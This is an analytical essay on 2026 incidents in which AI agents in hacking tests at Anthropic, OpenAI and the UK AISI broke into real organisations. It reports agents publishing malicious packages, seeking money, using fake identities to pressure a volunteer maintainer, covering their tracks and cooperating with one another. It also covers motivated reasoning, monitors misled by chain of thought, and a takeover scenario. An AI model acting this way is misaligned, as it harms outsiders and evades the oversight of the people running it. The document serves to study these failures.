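An agent could have done more by telling a person. METR searched all its records and found between three and six agents that had considered this, but none did it. Some decided that reporting wasn't part of their task, and others couldn't see how to do it. One agent recognised evidence of a massive security breach at Hugging Face and considered whether it could notify anyone, but concluded that there was "no user" to tell.

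## The Anthropic and UK government tests that reached real organisations

After OpenAI admitted on 21 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for anything similar. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 runs of hacking tests, and by the next day it had found three cases in which a Claude model had got into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic published the first public account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. By then it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

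The first search missed some records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, and then searched about 481 million records without finding another as serious. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published in September, covers all four cases and the experiments Anthropic ran to explain them.

These cases were simpler than the one at OpenAI. Each agent worked alone, and none had to break out of a sandbox, because someone had left the test machines connected to the internet by mistake. The cases therefore show more clearly what a single agent will do to reach a single goal.

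### What Anthropic told the models

All four cases happened in capture-the-flag tests built by the same outside company, Irregular. Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. The models had been through their normal safety training, but they ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products.

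A person with these instructions would probably also start by assuming that everything within reach was part of the exercise. Test designers often include realistic companies and websites, so a target's realism is weak evidence that it is real. But each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the model saw more that didn't fit the assumption as the run went on.

### Three models that met real systems

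In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 cut its target off from the network by mistake, which made the task impossible. The model realised this and tried to give up, but an error in Anthropic's test software kept the run going. It tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it got into a machine belonging to an outside party, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its budget.

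Anthropic is less worried about this case than the others, largely because the model tried to stop. But the model never questioned whether it had permission to attack the machine, and it considered that the machine might be unrelated to the test in only about 1 percent of its reasoning passages.

The second model, Claude Opus 4.7, had to find the name of one user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then found and attacked a real company with a nearly identical name. The model made the same mistake in four separate runs, in which it took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the worst run, it also downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user's account.

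When Anthropic interrupted copies of the run to ask Opus 4.7 whether the company was real, the model said it was in 89 percent of its answers, but in 75 percent it also said it was authorised to be there. It reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise because it was reachable from the test network and had the right name. When Anthropic then asked who had given the authorisation, the model admitted every time that it had none.

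To find out what would have stopped the attack, Anthropic replayed it. In a replay, researchers cut off the record of a run at a chosen point, change something in it, and let the model continue. They do this many times and count how often the model still does the harmful thing. With no changes, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69 percent of replays. Adding a record that showed the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67 percent). A notice on the company's system that access wasn't permitted reduced the rate to 23 percent, and in most of those cases the model only read data. A message from the test's operator forbidding access reduced it to zero. This model therefore responded to limits when it came across them, although it hadn't looked for them.

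The third model was an internal research model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release. It was working on its task as intended when the test software shut down its target, which was set to run for only 24 hours. The model went looking for the target and reached the internet. It ran a series of checks on whether this internet was real and decided that it was inside a sealed replica. It then scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets, assumed some nearby machines were other competitors' targets, and broke into one of them. Much later it saw the name of a real company, declared it out of scope, and stopped.

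In July, Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign, since the model that stopped by itself was the newest of the three it had found by then. The replays made it look more like luck. When Anthropic restarted the run from the moment the model had recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. Anthropic isn't sure what would have happened in longer replays. If every further ten actions gave the model a fresh 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would have a 43 percent chance of stopping within 100 actions:

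1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.43

But if the same reasoning kept leading it to the same decision, it might never stop.

Anthropic changed the instructions to say that this model could end the run without a penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. In replays from just after the target disappeared, the model then gave up within four turns every time. In replays from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40 percent of the time.

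### How Mythos 5 came to look for money

Anthropic is most concerned about the case of Claude Mythos 5, which was assigned to hack another fictional company. Within about 30 actions, it had found credentials inside the exercise that also let it reach the real internet. It then read that an employee of the company regularly installed a certain software package from PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package there, wait for the employee to install it, and collect their credentials.

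Each step of this plan depended on another:

- To publish a package, it needed an account with PyPI.
- To open an account, it needed an email address.
- To get an email address, it needed a phone number.
- To get a phone number, it needed money.

An agent whose only task was to retrieve one hidden piece of data searched for cryptocurrency and tried credentials for online payment services. It got no money, but it eventually found a free email address that worked, opened the account, and published its package about 1,400 actions into the run.

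Fifteen outside systems installed the package and ran its code. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies, which routinely install new packages in isolated environments to check them. One company's scanner exposed its credentials in the process, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The model was preparing a second malicious package when its session ran out of time, after 1,881 actions.

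Money here was an instrumental goal of the kind Bostrom described, but Mythos 5 didn't seek it for general use. It tried to get money for a phone number, and went back to looking for email providers when it couldn't get any. The victim, a security company, also hadn't been chosen as a target by anyone. The company's own scanner had run the code before Mythos 5 had any information that the company existed.

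### What Mythos 5 made of the evidence

Early in the run, Mythos 5 noted that the site's protection against automated visitors "smells like the REAL internet". It reasoned that if so, publishing the package would be a real attack and not okay. In its next passage of reasoning, it decided that the internet was simulated, because it didn't recognise the genuine organisations vouching for the security of its connections and thought the systems' 2026 date must be staged. When the security companies' scanners began to install its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

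Anthropic first treated this as an honest mistake, a view it gave up after running the following experiments.

It first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. It showed fresh copies of the model each result from the run separately, without the history, and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described the results as real in only about 1 percent of its actions, and as part of the simulation in 72 percent. In the rest, it hadn't addressed the question.

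This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias. Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the original model had to raise the matter itself. Anthropic had also told the original model that it was in a simulation, so it had good reason to think so.

But that reason should have lost its force as the evidence built up. Suppose the instructions leave a model 99 percent sure that everything it can reach is simulated, and that each new sign is twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that the internet is real start at 1 to 99 and double with every sign:

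odds after n signs = (1/99) × 2ⁿ

After seven signs, the model should put the probability that it is on the real internet slightly above 50 percent, and after ten, at 91 percent. This assumes that the signs are independent, which they wouldn't entirely be, because a simulation good enough to fake one could probably fake others. A careful model might therefore need more than ten signs, but its confidence should still move towards the truth.

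Mythos 5, by contrast, became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems as the run went on. Anthropic paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model about this possibility. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88 percent of its answers. The figure was about 15 percent by action 250 and close to zero by the time the model published the package. It rose back to around 40 percent after the model replaced its long history with a summary, which long-running agents do to save space. This fits Anthropic's view that the accumulated history helped bias the model.

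Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would see (27 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent in ordinary answers). Sometimes the model gave a low estimate of the risk, such as 10 percent, and Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of these cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated, and in 7 percent it stopped or scaled back its actions.

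Anthropic then tested whether a stronger belief that the internet was real would change what the model did. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the researchers replaced an earlier result with one containing clearer signs of a real system. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45 percent. In one replay, it wrote that the site looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

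Only a plain statement that the host was live on the public internet, and not a replica, stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the package by its original route in every replay. When Anthropic added this statement, the model still looked for a simulated place to publish the package in 22 percent of replays. A reminder of the task's scope also stopped the model in most replays, provided it was the last thing the model had read.

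Mythos 5's results look most like those of an agent that treats any remaining doubt about whether the internet is real as permission to continue. They fit less well with honest belief in the simulation, because a model that believed in it should have become more cautious as its doubts grew. Nor do they fit well with a model that knew the internet was real and didn't care, since it shouldn't have stopped when someone told it so.

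Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity using a tool that describes it in words. In 19 percent of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the descriptions contained signs that it was representing them as real. But the descriptions can include made-up details, and Anthropic regards these results as only weak support.

### Rebuilding the test as a simulation

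Four cases involving different models and faults can't show how common this behaviour is. Anthropic therefore built simulated versions, again with another AI model playing the outside world. In the main version, the agent gets a capture-the-flag test that it can solve only by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting malware or breaking into an outsider's system.

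Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82 percent of 150 runs. The newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent of runs respectively, and Sonnet 5 did so in 12 percent.

Anthropic warns against taking these rates at face value. The AI playing the outside world tries to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Nobody knows how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permissions. Whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful, it had first stated that its surroundings were simulated, which was true. In 24 percent of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 instead treated the infrastructure as real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors.

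Replays of the real incidents are a useful check because their evidence came from real systems. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 itself held back in about 23 percent of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85 percent and Opus 5 in all of them. But when Anthropic put Opus 5 in the position of the research model that had lost its target, it almost never held back. The newer models did better overall, but Opus 5's restraint depended heavily on the situation.

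The behaviour also occurred outside hacking tests. Anthropic gave the models ordinary programming and data jobs that they couldn't finish without probing or breaking the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70 percent of runs, Mythos 5 in 59 percent, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

### The UK government's test

Anthropic's four cases all involved a false statement about internet access, but a case at AISI, the British government's testing institute, did not. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a test in which the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. The institute didn't tell them what else they could or couldn't use the access for, because it had assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need telling.

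AISI did 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks, with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving the test systems and stopped every run within about an hour. It later found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

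A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions during one long attempt to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, proposed its change, and created several fake identities to press one of the volunteers into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code.

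The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no cooperation between agents in its own four cases, but the British case had both. One agent left messages on a public website offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI's agents had done roughly the same thing in shared storage.

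Many of the agents at OpenAI had been given an impossible task, and in some of these runs a mistake in the instructions similarly led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the intended scope. In other runs, the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still targeted outsiders. Experiments in ScopeBench and elsewhere suggest that a solvable task makes this less likely.

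AISI wrote in its technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that it was "uncertain to what extent the model recognised it was taking actions against real people".

### Where AISI and Anthropic differ

Both organisations published follow-up investigations on 23 October. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeats Anthropic's replay experiments in a different form. The researchers took the summary that Mythos 5 was working from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

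With about four additions, the model said more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it attacked every time. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They point out that a note in a summary carries less authority than an instruction from a user. Still, the pattern is close to the one in Anthropic's tests, in that hints changed what the model said without stopping the attacks, and an explicit statement stopped most of them.

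Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer wasn't real. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and found that every one the models used favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had simply been careless, some of its errors should have favoured the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

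Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven tested in the replays, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. For the OpenAI models, this result depended on how the question was worded.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the same nine runs of Mythos 5. Anthropic calls the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because of their awareness of being tested.

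The disagreement starts from a second experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues. They ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The results below are for the four models that also appear in Anthropic's simulation.

| Model | Anthropic's simulation: at least one severely harmful action | AISI's simulation: tried to deliver malicious code |
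|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

According to AISI's figures, the newer Anthropic models have almost stopped doing this. But Järviniemi and colleagues don't confidently attribute the change to better alignment, because while working on the task these models often considered that they might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether they would behave as intended. They did so far more often than Mythos 5, which considered it in only 2 percent of runs. A model that behaves well because it detects a test may behave differently when it doesn't detect one.

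Anthropic had suggested in September that biased reasoning had become less common because of changes to its training. This has some experimental support, since a version of Mythos 5 given more training in respecting limits showed less biased reasoning than the released one. But Anthropic also measured this in simulations, so AISI's doubt applies here too. AISI's caution seems right for now. The replays of real incidents somewhat support Anthropic's view, but most covered only a single turn.

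A model may be more likely to attack if it concludes that its surroundings are fake, but it tends to hold back if it concludes that someone is checking its conduct. This may partly explain why Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 look so much worse in Anthropic's simulation than in AISI's, as may the broader range of actions that Anthropic counted. The result for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret for the same reason. That model tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of AISI's runs, the second-highest rate, but in 89 percent of runs it had stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

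The models also gave different reasons for not attacking. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 mostly reported practical obstacles, such as failing to open an account. The attack rates measured for those two may therefore reflect skill as much as restraint, and might have been higher if there had been an easier route.

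### The false murder tip and other small cases

On 9 October, two weeks before the assessment of the British case, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on less dramatic behaviour. It groups the cases into four kinds. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or a token, and evaded limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic judged that the impact was minimal and that the cases were much less serious than the four break-ins.

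The best-known case involved no hacking. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled it in. Although the page didn't describe anyone, the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named there, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

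Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The rules didn't mention forms in general, and none clearly covered the form in front of the model. Schneier illustrated this difficulty with the request for coffee. Nobody writing rules for a web-browsing exercise would think to forbid false evidence in a murder case. The model's task was open-ended but not impossible, and it hadn't spent hours failing at it.

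The model also submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before sending them, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026).

The police system marked the murder tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News, 81 days after the model had sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

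## Whether these were errors, recklessness or bad engineering

Hardly anyone disputes what the agents did in the summer of 2026, but there are four competing explanations of why it happened.

One explanation is error, meaning that the model had a false belief about its situation, such as that a real company was part of the exercise. If error is the whole explanation, the model should stop once someone corrects the belief.

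Another possibility is recklessness, where the model knew or suspected that it was outside its scope or might hurt someone, and carried on because that served the task. We'd then expect it to mention the limit and cross it anyway. We'd also expect better evidence that a target is real to affect its actions less than what it writes.

The model might also have had a goal of its own, unrelated to the task, such as gathering money or spreading copies of itself. It would then take things it didn't need for the task, or keep going after the task was finished or cancelled.

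Finally, the people who built the test may have failed, for instance by ignoring warnings or leaving out a basic precaution that would have prevented the break-in.

Bad engineering is compatible with any of the other three explanations, because it explains how a model could reach a real company but not why the model attacked it. The British government's test helps separate access from behavior, because AISI deliberately gave all seven models the same internet access. Five of them never acted against outsiders in their 44 runs, whereas at Mythos 5's rate there would have been about nine cases. Differences in skill may explain some of this gap. Still, AISI's choices made the attacks possible but don't explain why one model carried out nearly all of them.

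### The case for bad engineering

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, attributes the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI "sidelining very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented it. She thinks talk of autonomy or intent is convenient for OpenAI because it absolves the company of responsibility and makes its models look unstoppable.

The law professor Kate Klonick (2026) quotes two security specialists with a similar view in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*. Dan Guido, who runs the security company Trail of Bits, called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Jake Williams, who works at IANS Research, blamed a massive failure of control and asked why, if that was the cause, any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again.

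Klonick is most interested in how OpenAI told the story. When OpenAI says its models were capable enough to break out and hack a real business, it is also praising them, so "the apology doubles as an advertisement". OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, which made the victim a user of the same models for defence. Klonick borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype", which means criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to promote them. She doesn't think OpenAI staged the incident, and she concedes that AI safety researchers can plausibly claim vindication. She worries that lawmakers will respond to the powerful machine in OpenAI's story when they should be dealing with a firm that cut corners.

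The computer scientist Cal Newport points out that a language model can't break into anything by itself, because other software has to carry out its commands. People who use these models know that they sometimes come up with strange plans, and OpenAI had set this system up to hack. Newport thinks the mistake was running such plans through powerful tools with nobody checking them. He cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident" and that its staff were unsurprised when one happened.

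Klonick and Newport wrote before the detailed August reports, which mostly strengthened their case. OpenAI had let the June run continue despite an alarm, and in July it took 11 days to notice that agents had reached the internet again. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Anthropic believes that its incidents wouldn't have happened if its test environments had been isolated as intended.

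This argument can go further than its supporters usually take it, because people also decide how a model behaves. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained on some tasks designed to teach limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The second was trained without these tasks and penalised for asking the user unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse in Anthropic's behaviour tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks removing those tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad conduct.

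In an Anthropic experiment, a model deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38 percent of runs of a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, while none of eight released Claude models did. If a model is reckless, its developers' training choices may therefore be part of the reason.

### What a weak sandbox doesn't explain

In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the idea that OpenAI simply misconfigured a sandbox. OpenAI had repaired its sandboxes repeatedly, and its models kept finding new ways out. He quotes an OpenAI employee saying "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do."

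That reply only partly succeeds. If OpenAI knew that its sandboxes leaked, it had more reason to physically separate the test machines from other networks, as DARPA did in 2016. Joshua Saxe, co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, suggested this in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, though he said he didn't know the details of OpenAI's setup.

But physical separation isn't practical for much of what agents do. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 Sol, also quoted by Mowshowitz, describes a user who asked the model to keep a data-processing job running. The job couldn't read its files, so the model searched for stored credentials and moved some to another machine without permission. A better sandbox wouldn't have helped, because the user wanted the model to work on those machines. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites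 researchers who say that better security controls alone won't prevent more incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

OpenAI does not put all the blame on its security either. In a passage quoted by the programmer Manton Reece (2026), its August report describes the agents' behaviour as misaligned and says a key driver was that they rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible.

Much of the public argument was about whether the agents had "gone rogue", and some of it was only about what the word means. The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Scientific American that they hadn't, because the system "was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, without any malicious goal. That is closer to Woodward's view than it sounds, but Hobbhahn also disputed that the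 system had just done as it was told, since hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, Oli Buckley, another cybersecurity professor, compared the agents to a dog told to fetch a ball. If the garden gate is open, the dog may go to the park for the easiest one, and nobody would call it rogue. The comparison describes a narrow goal well, but the dog doesn't know that the park is off limits, while METR found agents that went ahead after writing that Hugging Face was outside their permission.

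Klonick's point about advertising is a good reason to be suspicious of OpenAI's wording, but it doesn't make the account untrue. METR's version is more alarming and less flattering than OpenAI's first one. The agents spent days attacking a company to get past a check that OpenAI wasn't using. Other companies don't claim to have solved the problem. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, as saying that no lab has a robust solution.

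### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described its three known incidents as "closer to operational failures". The models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their chains of thought, so the company concluded that they had attacked real targets by mistake. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

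Its new explanation was a combination of biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both. In a business simulation, for example, Claude Fable 5 had found reasons to fix prices after calling the practice unethical.

The replays of Mythos 5 did most to change the company's mind. In them, clearer evidence that the system was real changed what the model wrote but hardly affected what it did. If the model had attacked because it falsely believed the system wasn't real, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks.

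In replays, Anthropic also inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When this was the last thing the model had read, it stopped 90 percent of the time. When it had worked for one more turn after the reminder, it stopped 55 percent of the time, and after three more turns, 40 percent. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A mistake about whether the internet was real can't easily explain this decline, since the scope was the same three turns later. Anthropic calls it a "momentum effect", meaning that the model continues partly because it has already been continuing.

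The company also faults Mythos 5 for never systematically testing whether the internet was real, even though its plan involved things like searching for cryptocurrency, which are unlikely to be part of a hacking exercise. In five places, the model wrote that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated. None of those steps was harmful in itself, so these notes are only weak evidence of indifference.

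Like Anthropic's investigators, one of the company's AI monitors was misled by taking the model at its word. When Anthropic showed it the record of the incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because it believed the claim in the model's chain of thought that everything was simulated. When the chain of thought was removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

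Some of the bias may have a more innocent explanation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right. In one training task, Mythos 5 decided to buy a ticket with a colleague's credit card because it believed, correctly, that it was in "a sandbox anyway". A habit like this would produce one-sided mistakes even if the model had no motive to finish the task. AISI's finding that every invalid argument favoured a simulated target therefore doesn't settle whether the reasoning was motivated. The replays in which the model's stated belief changed but its actions didn't are better evidence of recklessness.

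Error and recklessness are also hard to separate in a model that has learned not to harm real people. Anthropic asked its internal research model 300 times whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It answered no 225 times, but in 210 of those answers it carried on with the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it would do. The model was right to have a rule against harming real people, but its belief about the target let it carry on without breaking that rule. Anthropic says its researchers sometimes disagreed about questions such as what it means for a model to hold a belief.

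### How well each explanation fits the cases

The table leaves out the possibility that the models had goals of their own, because the investigations found no sign of that in any of these cases.

| Case | Evidence on error | Evidence on recklessness | What people got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Wrong about how the test was scored, but not about whom they were attacking | Wrote that the attack was out of scope, then joined it | Impossible tasks; an alarm in June that didn't stop the run |
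| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test | Called most of what it saw simulated | Acted about as often when it wrote that the target might be real | Told the model it had no internet access when it did |
| Opus 4.7 | Knew the company was real but thought it had permission | Questioned its permission in only 1.5% of replays | The same false statement; no stated scope |
| Anthropic's research model | Decided that the internet was a replica in 75% of replays | Explained away signs that the internet was real | The same false statement; a target that shut down during the run |
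| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Thought the machines belonged to the exercise | Never questioned its permission, but tried to give up eight times | A software error that kept it from quitting |
| Mythos 5 in the British test | Often took a real volunteer for an AI | Kept attacking in replays that stated he was a real person | No stated limits on using the internet |

The case for error is strongest for the research model. It stopped every time Anthropic's researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and never stopped when they began it with a statement that everything was simulated. But error doesn't fully explain its behavior. When the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it left targets on the internet alone but always began looking for simulated ones to attack.

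The OpenAI case is the hardest to explain as an error, because METR found no agent that thought the attack was part of the test. Every row involves bad engineering, but the mistakes differ. Proper isolation of the test would have prevented the Anthropic cases, whereas AISI hadn't tried to isolate its agents from the internet.

### No sign of a goal beyond the task

No investigation described here found a model pursuing a final goal unrelated to its task. Anthropic reports no evidence of such a goal in its four incidents, and METR found that nearly all the reasons for the attack on Hugging Face stemmed from trying to pass the test.

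The data the agents looked for supports the same conclusion. When Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, first read the logs, he was puzzled that the intruder was looking only at cybersecurity datasets. "Human attackers, they don't want that. They want something they could sell," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Mowshowitz.

Several agents also lost interest in an attack when it stopped being useful or when they could quit. The agent that coordinated much of the cheating at OpenAI treated Hugging Face's systems as a possible way to replace the program it had to attack. When other agents found no way to do this through those systems, it seemed to lose interest in the break-in. Anthropic's research model readily quit in replays where it could do so without a penalty just after its target disappeared. A system with ambitions of its own would have had little reason to stop in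 either case.

The OpenAI agents' willingness to help each other was the closest thing to a goal beyond the task. One agent, KAM1196A, had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own attempt, then tried to delay it. Another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of others. KAM1196A reasoned that its gut said no but "continuity and fairness says go", and it apparently went ahead. Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, worries that cooperation like this lets AI systems "alter their own goals through collective bootstrapping", as quoted in Platformer. His worry is reasonable because a group can end up with a project that nobody assigned to its members, though this group's project was still to cheat on the test its members were taking.

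These findings are limited because METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and because a model that was hiding a goal might not write it down. However, these agents wrote openly about cheating, forging records and attacking a company, so it would be odd if they had kept quiet only about a hidden goal.

Newport and some of the experts quoted by Live Science stress that the models had no malicious intent. They are probably right, and this counts against the idea that the models had ambitions of their own. It is less reassuring about narrow goals, because Russell's argument never depended on malice. As a reader commented on Newport's article, a highly competent AI pursued a goal narrowly, and "No 'malicious intent' is needed for this to be extremely dangerous." Developers can't prevent attacks on hospitals or companies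 just by finding models with hidden ambitions, because an ordinary test question was enough to lead to an attack in these cases.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, was much more alarmed. In late August, she wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover that starts with agents taking over the AI company itself. Her starting point was the typical reward hacks known six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test or opened an answer file. The 50 percent is her impression of how far behaviour had moved since then, not the probability of a takeover.

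Cotra expects that another equally large jump in scale, cooperation, deceptiveness and the ambition of agents' misaligned goals could lead them to try to keep a hidden group of agents running inside a company. That group could then bring in newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. Her reasoning doesn't require a model that starts out wanting power.

The main weakness in this scenario is that the goals would have to last much longer. The July agents worked together for days and passed notes to their successors, but they were still trying to pass one test, and they made little effort to hide from people. Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden better if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. She predicted that leading agents would probably be able to set up such a hidden group within six months, by the end of February 2027.

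## The case that the main danger is people using AI to attack

Cotra's worry is about agents that turn against the company running them. In 2016 Barack Obama told his security team to worry first about people, and the argument for doing so is simple:

1. Many people already want to break into other people's systems, among them spies, thieves and extortionists.
2. AI makes these people more capable and makes each attack cheaper.
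3. They choose targets where a break-in will pay them or hurt someone else, and they try to stay hidden, so a successful attack does more damage than an accident would.
4. Most of the harm from AI break-ins will therefore come from people who meant to cause it.

Hardly anyone disputes the argument's first step. It also gives the conclusion some initial support, because the OpenAI and Anthropic cases each took a combination of mistakes, while a thief needs only a motive and a tool. But calling human misuse the main danger means comparing it with attacks that nobody told agents to make, so the conclusion also depends on how often those attacks happen and how much damage they do.

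In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this takes neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They count major technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal" too. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species with a will of its own. If they are right, the danger of an AI that can break into systems depends mostly on who is using it.

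Besides misuse, they discuss accidents, arms races and misalignment. They mainly recommend resilience, meaning that society should be able to absorb and recover from harm whatever its source. They warn that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, over decades, because organisations take much longer to adopt a technology than inventors take to produce it. This is less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker can try a new model the day it comes out, without the purchasing, testing, approval and staff training that a hospital needs before it can use new software.

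### What attackers have done with AI so far

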